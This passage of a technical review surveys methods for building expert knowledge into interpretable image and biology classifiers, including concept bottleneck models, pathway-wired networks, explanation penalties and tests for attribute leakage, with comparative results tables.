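| Reconstruction, so different scenes must get different attribute values | 6 | Yes |
| Labels for both attributes, but only on scenes with a red light and no pedestrian | 9 | No |
| Labels for "red light" on every scene | 4 | No |
| A second task: an ambulance that stops only for pedestrians | 4 | No |
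| The second task and the "red light" labels | 1 | No |
| Each attribute computed from its own part of the image | 1 | No |

Reconstruction requires no expert time, but it cannot exclude the swap, since swapped attributes describe the scene just as completely. Labels exclude it, but only in the kinds of scene that are labeled. The second task helps because its rule treats the two attributes differently. A second rule that was also symmetric, such as "sound the horn if there is both a red light and a pedestrian", would not exclude the swap. The method in the last row depends on this particular rule and on knowing where in the image to look for each attribute.

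A network might still find the intended solution among the 27, but Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in their experiments even with large, unbiased datasets, and no remedy that worked in every case. Shortcuts come mainly from the rules, so changing the reasoning method does not solve the problem. They affect both penalties such as the semantic loss and systems that compute the class directly from the rule. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, also discuss the limits of reconstruction and attribute labels as remedies. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

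A few labels can still be very effective if the network extends them to similar inputs. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) does this with prototypes, representative examples of each attribute. With one labelled example per attribute, attribute F1 rose from 4% to 96% on a handwritten-digit task and from 25% to 94% on a geometric-figure task. The theory behind the method assumes that inputs with the same attribute value form clusters in the network's internal representation. If images with hidden legs and images with visible legs fall into the same cluster because they show the same species, one label will not separate them.

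### Graphs between attributes and classes

A graph of relations contains less information than a rule. It records that one attribute may influence another, or that a class may depend on an attribute, without specifying how. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such a graph into a CBM and call the result CREAM. In its simplest form, the network computes a hidden number zᵢ for each attribute i, and the attribute values are

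cⱼ = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j or if the graph lets attribute i influence attribute j, and 0 otherwise. Training can adjust wᵢⱼ, but a zero in A removes the connection permanently. A second table of zeros and ones does the same for the links from attributes to classes. For mutually exclusive attributes, CREAM replaces the sigmoid with a softmax.

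Kalampalikis and colleagues tested CREAM on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of ten kinds of clothing. Their graph has eight attributes, with "clothes" and "goods" at the top and "tops", "bottoms", "dresses", "outers", "accessories" and "shoes" below them. Each class depends on one of the lower six. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts depend on "tops", and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots on "shoes". Someone who knew only the true attributes could identify the other four classes but would have to guess among the three classes in each of these groups, for an accuracy of 60%.

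| Model | Clothing: attribute accuracy | Clothing: class accuracy | CUB: attribute accuracy | CUB: class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 96.7% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 73.8% |
| CREAM, attributes only | 99.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| CREAM with a side channel | 99.1% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary network | – | 92.7% | – | 74.9% |

The CBM's accuracy on clothing is 31 points higher than its attributes can justify, so the attributes must leak information about the class. A CBM's score for "shirt" can use tiny variations in irrelevant values such as "dresses", while CREAM's can use only "tops". When Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the graph among the attributes but let every class use every attribute, accuracy rose to 90%, or to 68% with the softmax. So the sparse links from attributes to classes stopped this leakage. On CUB, the same test cannot detect leakage, because the voted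 labels identify every species and no model can exceed 100%.

When the list of attributes is incomplete, the designer can add a side channel, a residual path that computes an extra number for each class from the image. Training randomly switches the whole channel off, often 80% of the time, to discourage the classifier from relying on it. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the attributes' share of the predictive power and recommend keeping it above 0.5. The share was 0.80 for clothing, but shuffling the side channel's values between images still lowered accuracy by 35 points, so about a third of the predictions depended on information outside the named attributes.

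Experts who know only part of the graph can keep all other possible connections in the model. This is also safer when they are unsure, because training can shrink the weight of an unnecessary connection but cannot add a missing one. On CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues linked all attributes of the same kind, such as colors or patterns, with one another and let every species depend on every attribute.

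CREAM can also pass corrections through the graph, so that changing "goods" to "clothes" should make "tops" more likely. It works backwards from the corrected value to the hidden number zᵢ and then recomputes the other attributes. In practice, correcting the two upper attributes hardly changed class accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues blame numerical problems in the backward step and the weak influence of the upper attributes on the lower ones. The graph allows such influence but does not require it, and here the network mostly predicted each attribute from its own hidden number.

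*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) introduces a related design whose arrows are meant to run from real-world causes to their effects. Each attribute is a linear function of the attributes that point to it. The graph cannot contain cycles, which rules out CREAM's graph for CUB, where the links run in both directions. Class accuracy was similar to that of other models on most tasks. For celebrity faces, it was 74.7%, compared with 71.1% for a CBM with a linear second stage and 75.0% for an ordinary network. In a test on faces by Kalampalikis and colleagues, the causal model was less accurate than a CBM and hardly improved during the first few corrections.

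Class accuracy cannot show whether a graph is right. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced their graph of facial attributes with one that an algorithm had inferred from data, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.6%, well within the variation between runs. They did not try a random graph, but biologists have done so in networks with much larger graphs, and their results give less support for using expert knowledge.

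### Relations learned from data

If the training images have attribute labels, a model can learn the relations from them. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, assumes that every image belongs to one of K unnamed latent classes, each with a typical combination of attributes. They are distinct from the classes that the model predicts. The model estimates the probability πₖ(x) of each latent class for an image x, and the probability of attribute j within it,

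pₖⱼ(x) = σ(μⱼ(x) + bₖⱼ),

where μⱼ(x) is evidence from the image and bₖⱼ records how typical the attribute is of latent class k. Within a latent class the attributes are independent. They become related because nobody knows for certain which latent class an image belongs to.

When a birder corrects an attribute, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the latent classes, then uses these to update the probabilities of the other attributes. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to belong to either of two latent classes. A black crown has a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.2 in the second, and a black throat has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.45. If the birder confirms the black crown, the class probabilities become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2, which normalize to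 0.82 and 0.18. The probability of a black throat rises to 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.67.

On CUB, this model identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 67.3% for a CBM that passes on only yes-or-no attribute values. After five corrections, this model identified 96.9% and the yes-or-no CBM 76.8%. A stochastic CBM, which relates attributes through a bell-shaped distribution like the one in Marcou and colleagues' Res-SCBM, reached 87.5%.

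CUB's voted labels are unusually favorable to this method because they contain at most 200 different combinations of attributes, one per species. Park's search for the best settings allowed up to 200 latent classes, and he initialized them before training by grouping images with similar attribute labels. The latent classes can therefore come close to a list of species, although some combine several, such as one that included blackbirds, a crow and other all-black birds. Five answers about a bird's attributes can then narrow down its species.

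CIFAR-10 is a better test of relations between attributes than CUB, because CLIP labelled each image separately. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the whole course of corrections, was 84.5% for Park's model, 83.0% for the stochastic CBM and 81.9% for the plain CBM. Learned relations still helped, but much less than the CUB results suggest.

The model can also allow for mistaken corrections. When Park made 20% of the answers on CUB wrong, average accuracy fell to 82.3% if the model treated every answer as correct, slightly below the plain CBM. If the model was given the error rate, accuracy was 93.7%, while no other model exceeded 84.0%. With the error rate given, an answer that conflicts with all the others has little effect. The loss leaves out missing attribute labels, but with 70% of them missing, the stochastic CBM was more accurate on CUB, at 67.3% compared with 65.6%.

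This model has no input for a rule the birder already knows. It can make "red and blue" very unlikely but never impossible, because no attribute probability is ever exactly 0 or 1. It also learns accidental relations as readily as real ones. For example, it would learn from Farhadi and colleagues' photographs that wheels go with metal, a rule no mechanic would write down. It would then raise the probability of "metallic" when someone confirmed that a wooden carriage has a wheel.

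### Copying an ontology into the wiring

The oldest way to supply known relations is to base the network's structure on them. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to KBANN, a 1990 method that turned a hierarchy of expert rules into a network's units and connections. Training could refine those rules but not discover new ones.

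Biologists now do this on a much larger scale, using catalogues called ontologies that list which genes take part in which processes and which processes belong to broader ones. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* describes the usual construction. The first layers represent genes and narrow processes, and each later layer represents broader processes. A connection has a trainable weight if the ontology links the two terms it joins, and otherwise its weight stays at 0.

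DCell uses the Gene Ontology in this way to predict how deleting genes affects the growth of yeast. P-NET uses Reactome, a database of biological pathways, to predict the state of a prostate cancer from the patient's mutations. Each hidden unit is named after a known process, so a biologist can see which units respond strongly to a deletion. According to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, DCell predicts about as well as an unconstrained network. The same review mentions DeepGO, a network for predicting protein function whose developers later got better results without the hierarchy.

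The names of these units call for more caution than the names of a CBM's attributes, because the units are not trained to match measurements of the processes they are named after. The wiring guarantees only that the "cell death" unit, for example, receives signals from the genes listed under cell death. Many genes take part in several processes, so the unit could represent another process or a mixture of processes.

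Missing knowledge is also a problem for a fixed ontology, because a gene without an annotation has no path to the prediction. PINNet, a network for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, adds a fully connected path that includes such genes, though this brings back the usual problem of a residual path. *Deep GONet* uses a penalty to favor the connections in the Gene Ontology instead of fixing all others at zero, so the network can still learn other connections from the data.

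### Random wiring as a control

The connections in a pathway network follow biological knowledge, and typically 97% to 99% of the possible connections are absent. With thousands of genes and a few hundred patients, this sparsity alone could improve predictions by reducing overfitting. A comparison with a fully connected network therefore cannot separate the effect of the biological knowledge from the effect of sparsity.

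Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, separated them by randomizing the pathway connections in 15 published models with usable code and data, while keeping the number of connections per unit the same. For models that represent pathways as graphs or images, they shuffled the links or the assignment of genes to pathways. They trained each version 20 times on different splits of the data. The table shows six of the models, including the three with a significant difference. Ranges cover different choices of which connections to randomize.

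| Model | Task | Measure | Pathway wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Cancer state | Area under the ROC curve | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| BINN | Patient type, from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | Area under the ROC curve | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | Area under the ROC curve | 0.892 | 0.897 |
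| MPVNN | Cancer survival | Concordance index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

Random wiring was significantly better in PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN, and Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference in the other 12 models. The three differences are tiny, and the 20 divisions reuse the same patients, so these results are not good evidence that pathway wiring does harm. The absence of any clear advantage for pathway wiring is more convincing. The setup even favored it slightly, because Caranzano and colleagues tuned the settings for the pathway version whenever tuning was needed. They also repeated the randomization 30 times for five of the models, and the first result was typical.

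They then asked whether pathways at least improve the explanations. In DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important features were known to be related to tumors with pathway wiring, and 20 with random wiring. Both versions of PINNet gave significantly more importance to known Alzheimer's genes. In two other models, the feature rankings from the two versions had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. These tests concern the inputs, but biologists choose such networks for their named hidden units. The units of a randomly wired network do not correspond to any process, even if the network finds the right genes. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the unit called "cell death" represents cell death, since a network with meaningless units predicts equally well.

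Caranzano and colleagues suggest several reasons why the pathways did not help. The databases omit many genes, and they describe processes as fixed although diseases change them. Hidden units may also combine unrelated signals. These are faults of current databases and designs, so better annotations might still give a different result.

### Evidence for biological wiring

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* reports the opposite result. Shuffling the connections of a network modeled on signaling from the T-cell receptor, which immune cells use to recognize their targets, generally made its predictions worse. This is direct evidence against the claim that only sparsity matters, but it comes from one network. Shuffling may also have made training harder, for example by lengthening the paths from important genes to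 the output.

The same experiment compared the networks' explanations. At first, the shuffled networks highlighted known regulators of the receptor about as much as the original did. After the researchers corrected each unit's importance using networks trained on control inputs, the original was among the networks that highlighted known regulators most strongly. The shuffled networks that did equally well closely resembled the original, so shuffling had probably left some of the biology in place. If so, comparisons with randomly shuffled networks can underestimate the value of prior knowledge.

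Other evidence in favor of these networks is weaker. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review, cites findings that PINNet outperformed models without biological information and that removing the biological connections from another network worsened its predictions of drug response. Neither comparison controlled for sparsity. When Caranzano and colleagues did control for it in PINNet, the advantage disappeared. PINNet's fully connected path can compensate for bad connections, but they could not test whether this partly explained the result.

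### Stability of the explanations

Even when the wiring is correct, an explanation is of little use if retraining the network changes it. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET repeatedly and found that the importance of its units varied. Importance also depended on biases in the knowledge built into the network. For instance, a much-studied process may have more annotated genes and therefore more connections, which can make it look important in any disease. They had found both problems earlier in networks for single-cell data.

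They propose a way to control for both effects and report that it makes the explanations more specific. The review of visible networks attributes much of the instability to small samples and lists common remedies, such as randomly switching off units during training and restricting the weights. Stabilizing the weights would not remove a bias from the ontology, because every retrained network has the same connections.

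A biologist can check for both problems before starting a laboratory experiment. They can retrain the network from several random starts to see which processes keep a high rank, then train it on the same patients with shuffled outcomes to see which processes rank highly even when the outcomes are unrelated to the patients' data. A process that ranks highly in the first test but not the second is a better candidate for follow-up than one picked from a single trained network.

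## Telling the classifier which attributes and image regions should matter

A pathologist can explain in a few minutes that granule color identifies one type of white blood cell and that the cell's outline hardly helps. Labelling thousands of cells takes far longer and would not record this judgement. To use it in training, a designer needs a measure of how much the classifier relies on each attribute or image region. The loss then becomes

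L = L_class + λ · D(E(x), e),

where E(x) is an explanation computed from the network for input x, e is the explanation the expert wants, and D is the difference between them. The choice of E matters a great deal, because the penalty can only detect reliance that E measures.

### A pathologist's ranking of attributes

Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this idea to CBMs. To measure how important attribute l is for class k, they replace the attribute's value with zeros and compute the change in the class probability:

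Δₖₗ = |pₖ − pₖ(without l)|.

An expert ranks each attribute's importance for each class as high, medium or low, and training minimizes

L = φL_attr + L_class + λ[Σ_high (1 − Δₖₗ) + Σ_low Δₖₗ].

Suppose a CBM predicts with probability 0.90 that a cell is an eosinophil, a white blood cell with red granules. Without granule color, the probability falls by 0.40 to 0.50. If granule color is ranked high, it adds 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 to the penalty. Without cell shape, the probability falls by 0.01 to 0.89. If cell shape is ranked low, it adds that 0.01 to the penalty.

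The loss has no term for attributes of medium importance. It also ignores the direction of a change, so a pathologist can't specify that red granules should count for one cell type and against another.

For the blood cells, one pathologist ranked 11 attributes while looking at 50 images, ten of each cell type. Averaging her rankings for each cell type gave a table of 55 entries. The CBM still needed attribute labels for its training images. For skin lesions, Pang and colleagues took the rankings of 22 attributes from the discussion in an existing paper.

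They then tested the classifiers on images from the same source as the training data and on images from elsewhere, including blood cells imaged with different stains and microscopes. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over six network designs.

| Test images | Source | Without ranking | With ranking | Change across the six designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, PBC | Same as training | 99.7 | 99.7 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
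| Blood cells, Scirep | Different | 70.9 | 73.9 | +1.2 to +4.2 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | Different | 47.1 | 51.9 | +1.2 to +8.1 |
| Skin, Fitzpatrick 17k | Same as training | 76.3 | 76.8 | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| Skin, DDI | Different | 55.0 | 57.8 | +1.3 to +4.4 |

The pathologist's ranking improved F1 in all 18 comparisons on images from a different source. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 18 were improvements. Pang and colleagues also tried random rankings in one of the six designs. These raised F1 by 1.1 points on Scirep and lowered it by 1.8 on RaabinWBC, while the pathologist's ranking raised it by 4.2 and 4.0. So the content of the ranking seems to matter, unlike the biological wiring in most of Caranzano and colleagues' tests.

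Still, the ranking recovered only about a tenth of the F1 lost on the differently prepared blood cells. One likely reason is that the ranking helps the classifier use granule color but not recognize it under an unfamiliar stain.

### Penalties on image regions

Penalties on explanations began with input features such as pixels. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez introduced the best-known version in 2017 in *Right for the Right Reasons* (a different paper from the 2025 one on prototypes with the same main title). The expert marks irrelevant pixels with a mask, where Aᵢⱼ = 1 if pixel j of image i should not matter and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

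λ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ · ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log pₖ(xᵢ))²,

so it grows when a small change to a marked pixel would alter the log-probabilities of the classes. Ross and colleagues penalize irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant pixel should be. It can properly be small when the classifier is confident.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit, but it was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified only 55% of the test digits correctly. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored accuracy to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

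In a simpler task with colored pixels, two rules worked equally well. Switching the network from one rule to the other required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included masked images, masks on 50 images were enough.

The weight λ is hard to choose by maximizing accuracy on held-out data, because held-out images often contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalty about as large as the classification loss. When nobody can supply masks, they suggest training a network, penalizing the pixels it relied on most, and training again. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that use different evidence.

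In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition. This splits a class score into two parts, the contribution β of a chosen group of pixels, including interactions within the group, and the contribution of everything else. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds λ Σ|β − target| to the loss, with a target of zero for irrelevant groups.

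Rieger and colleagues applied CDEP to skin photographs in which about half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a colored patch next to them. A program found the patches by their color, so nobody had to mark them by hand. On test images without patches, CDEP raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.59, so most of the gain did not require a penalty. The gradient penalty lowered F1 to 0.46, though memory limits prevented the researchers from tuning it properly.

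CDEP also needs special rules for each type of network layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this may make CDEP difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which now dominate. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) simplifies the masks by using boxes around objects, which take less time to draw than exact outlines.

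### Learning importance from descriptions of the features

Sometimes experts can describe the inputs but can't say which ones matter. A biologist may know which genes regulate other genes without knowing how much each one contributes to Alzheimer's disease. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, train a second network g to predict each feature's importance from its description. The combined loss is

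L = L_pred + λ Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − G(M)‖₁,

where Φ(xᵢ) lists the importance of each feature for example i, M holds the descriptions, and G(M) lists g's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks. The predictor learns to rely on the features that g considers important, and g learns which descriptions go with important features.

In one test, the predictor estimated levels of an Alzheimer's-related protein from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. Each gene had four descriptors, such as whether it was a known regulator. In the other test, the predictor estimated how leukemia cells from 217 patients would respond to a drug. The table gives the mean squared error.

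| Training | Alzheimer's protein | Leukemia drug response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Network with a penalty on absolute weights | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Descriptions as extra inputs | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Attribution prior with random descriptions | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Attribution prior with real descriptions | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Random descriptions did not produce the same improvement, which suggests the real ones contributed useful knowledge. However, the gains over a simple penalty on the weights are smaller than the standard errors (0.12 to 0.13 for the protein and about 0.07 for the drug response).

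Weinberger and colleagues note that a single importance value per feature may not make sense for images, where the same pixel can show a wing in one photograph and sky in another. A list of attributes would suit the method better, because each attribute means the same thing in every image. A birder could describe each attribute by body part or by how much it varies with the season, and g could learn which kinds help to identify species.

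### Correcting attributes after a first training run

Experts may not think to forbid a cue until they see the classifier use it. In explanatory interactive learning, they therefore inspect a trained classifier's explanations, mark what is wrong, and have the classifier trained further. This changes how it treats future images, unlike an intervention on a single prediction.

A region mask can't express every correction. If every training image of one class contains a large gray cube, a mask can't tell the classifier to ignore the cube's color but still use its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built the CLEVR-Hans datasets around this problem. The misleading attributes vary freely in the test images. Their classifier first turns a scene into a table of objects and their attributes, then predicts the class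 from the table, so a user can mark individual attributes as relevant or irrelevant.

| Classifier and feedback | Accuracy, 3 classes | Accuracy, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no feedback | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, relevant objects outlined | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Attribute-based classifier, no feedback | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Attribute-based classifier, relevant attributes marked | 91.3% | 95.0% |

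These results are close to a best case, since the feedback was simulated and contained the complete class rules. Stammer and colleagues also tried giving only one instruction, that gray should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the gray cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, apparently because of the instruction.

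Attributes without names can be corrected too. A part-prototype network stores patches from training images, called prototypes, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, shows a user each prototype on the images that activate it most. The user can forbid a prototype or mark it as good. Further training then minimizes

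L = L_proto + λ_f · (average over classes of the highest activation on a forbidden patch) − λ_r · (average over classes of the lowest activation on a good patch),

where L_proto is the network's usual loss. The forgetting term keeps the network from learning the same cue again, and it applies to every image in which the cue appears.

In a test with five bird species, the researchers added a colored square to the training images of three species. Three corrections, one per square, raised F1 to the level of a network trained without squares. A competing method that penalizes pixels did not reach this level even with masks on every training image. However, identical squares are an easy target for a correction that generalizes across images.

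Natural backgrounds took more work. For five species chosen because backgrounds misled the network, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After the user forbade the branches for one species, the network started using a chain instead. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, mostly because of one species. The average share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.72 to 0.88 (calculated from the individual values; the paper gives 0.68 for the first figure).

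On chest x-rays, where text and other marks can reveal which images show COVID-19, corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54. The improvement is large, but the score is still too low for diagnosis.

### Removing an attribute and reweighting the images

A classifier that can't use one misleading cue may switch to another that occurs with it, as with the chain in the bird photographs. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, address this by changing the training data. In their method, CBDebug, the user marks unwanted attributes. CBDebug labels every training image with the classifier's own values for those attributes, then weights the images so that the attributes no longer predict the class.

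Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of waterbirds, 90 of them on water, and 100 of landbirds, 90 of them on land. If class and background were independent, each of the four combinations would have 50 photographs. CBDebug trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of class and background from randomly shuffled ones, and uses that classifier's odds to weight the photographs. Ideally, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 50/10, or 5. CBDebug also adds patches or images of the unwanted attributes to some low-weight photographs without changing their class labels.

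Six people marked attributes in two kinds of classifier. They looked through 100 to 200 prototypes in PIP-Net, a part-prototype network, and 10 to 30 named attributes in a post-hoc CBM. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, for Waterbirds and MetaShift, two image datasets with known misleading correlations.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
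|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove the attributes | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove and retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing attributes made the post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because it had few useful ones left. After ordinary retraining on Waterbirds, it replaced background attributes that users had removed, such as "lake" and "forest", with "water" and "bamboo". With CBDebug, its top attributes described birds. ProtoPDebug didn't help here, so its success with colored squares doesn't seem to carry over to less uniform backgrounds.

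The results for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds varied by about 16 points between sessions, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. CBDebug also assumes that an unwanted attribute is irrelevant to every class, so an expert cannot use it to forbid snow for "wolf" but keep it for "winter", which ProtoPDebug allows.

Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model do the marking. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 58.3% on Waterbirds. On celebrity faces, it rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A language model can easily reject a background as irrelevant, but identifying a subtle artifact in a medical image would probably still require an expert.

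### Satisfying the penalty while using the forbidden cue

The main objection to penalties on explanations is that a network's explanation can change while the network still relies on the cue. Suppose the predicted probability of "benign" is 0.05 when a patch's brightness is below 0.5 and 0.95 when it is above. At brightness 0 or 1, a small change in brightness doesn't affect the prediction, so the gradient and Ross and colleagues' penalty are both zero, even though the patch determines the prediction.

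The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from work on text. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, with a penalty for explanations that differed from the words people had marked as relevant. They checked the classifiers with explanation methods that the penalty had not used. In the table, 100 means an explanation ranks every marked word above every unmarked one. The last column is for training that forced the penalty to be low when applied to attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers.

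| Measure | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Low penalty on rollout enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| F1 for classifying reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |

Penalizing top-layer attention greatly improved the explanation based on that attention but hardly changed the others. The network apparently kept using the unmarked words in its lower layers, where the penalty did not apply. Enforcing agreement on rollout changed all the explanations but lowered F1 by about three points.

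The penalty on top-layer attention raised average F1 on film reviews from another source from 91.0 to 93.1, although the network did not rely more on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the gain to fewer training runs generalizing badly. Better results on new data therefore do not by themselves show that a classifier uses the experts' reasons. The same caution applies to Pang and colleagues' work on blood cells.

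The evidence from images is less clear. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) repeated the experiment with gray squares and measured how much of the forbidden corner each explanation highlighted. Ross and colleagues' penalty reduced this share from 23% to 0% for gradients, but two other explanation methods still highlighted part of the corner: 13% for GradCAM (down from 39%) and 32% for LIME (down from 60%). Penalizing three explanations at once lowered the share to 3.5% for GradCAM and 28% for LIME.

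The network's accuracy on test digits with random squares was 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without squares, so it can hardly have depended on the squares much. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it still relied on them, but the remaining highlights on the squares may be errors of GradCAM and LIME. Changing the square and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test than using a third explanation method.

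Even a penalty that works may leave other misleading cues in place. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports that after correcting one such cue in skin images, researchers found that the network also used dark corners. Recent work tries to supervise how a network selects its evidence as well as the final explanation. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) does this for geometrically transformed images and reports that the network's actual reliance on corresponding evidence also improves.

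In a CBM, removing an attribute from the second stage's input measures how much the prediction depends on that attribute's value, so this part of the explanation is hard to fake. But leakage is still possible. If the value for "granule color" partly measures a background stain that is darker around eosinophils, giving granule color a high rank would make the classifier rely more on the stain, even though the explanation would match the pathologist's ranking.

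## Checking that an attribute means what the experts intended

A pathologist who ranks granule color as important still has to check whether the classifier's value for it measures the granules or the stain around them. She can compare the values with her own labels, but even values that agree with every label can carry information about something other than granule color. Each label is either "present" or "absent", while a value can be any number between 0 and 1, so differences between values that match the same label can hold this extra information.

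### Information hidden in a correct value

Suppose a network gives "striped chest" a value c of 0.81 for every song sparrow and 0.87 for every Savannah sparrow. Both species have striped chests and both values round to "present", so the attribute accuracy is 100%. A second stage that scores "Savannah sparrow" as 100(c − 0.84) gives −3 for the song sparrows and 3 for the Savannah sparrows, which correspond to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The explanation lists stripes as the evidence, although stripes cannot distinguish the two species.

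Joint training favors this solution because it lowers the total loss. Predicting 0.81 instead of 0.87 for the song sparrows adds 0.07 to their attribute loss, which shrinks to 0.0007 under the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds. Telling the species apart lowers the class loss by about 0.64.

This is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

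I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where ĉ holds the unrounded values, c the rounded ones, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the class y. With equal numbers of the two sparrows, the rounded value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the unrounded value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. A value can also leak information about another attribute, for example if "striped chest" is slightly higher for birds with hooked bills.

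### The findings of 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, one of two 2021 papers that drew attention to the problem, used single-attribute CBMs to show leakage under joint training. It also used saliency maps to see which pixels affected the predicted attributes of birds. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" left out the leg. This happened with independent training too. However, the paper warns that saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

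Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage, where attribute values carry information beyond their intended meaning, even without joint training, the suspected cause. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using the attributes "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both attributes were always absent and should have allowed only 50% accuracy. They trained the attribute network first, without the odd and even labels, and then trained a second stage on its outputs, which reached 69% accuracy. An attribute's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so even the values for absent attributes carry some information about the digit's shape.

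Leakage was worse when the list left out attributes. In an artificial task with three independent attributes, Mahinpei and colleagues listed only two. Predicting the class from the true values of those two gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, but a jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing attribute did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that attribute and sometimes carried information about the listed ones instead.

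### Accuracy and calibration

Attribute accuracy is still the best place to start, because it is easy to measure and reveals gross errors. The labels need to come from experts who looked at each held-out image. An attribute fails this check if its predictions are no more accurate than always answering "absent", or if it has swapped meanings with another attribute, as in a reasoning shortcut.

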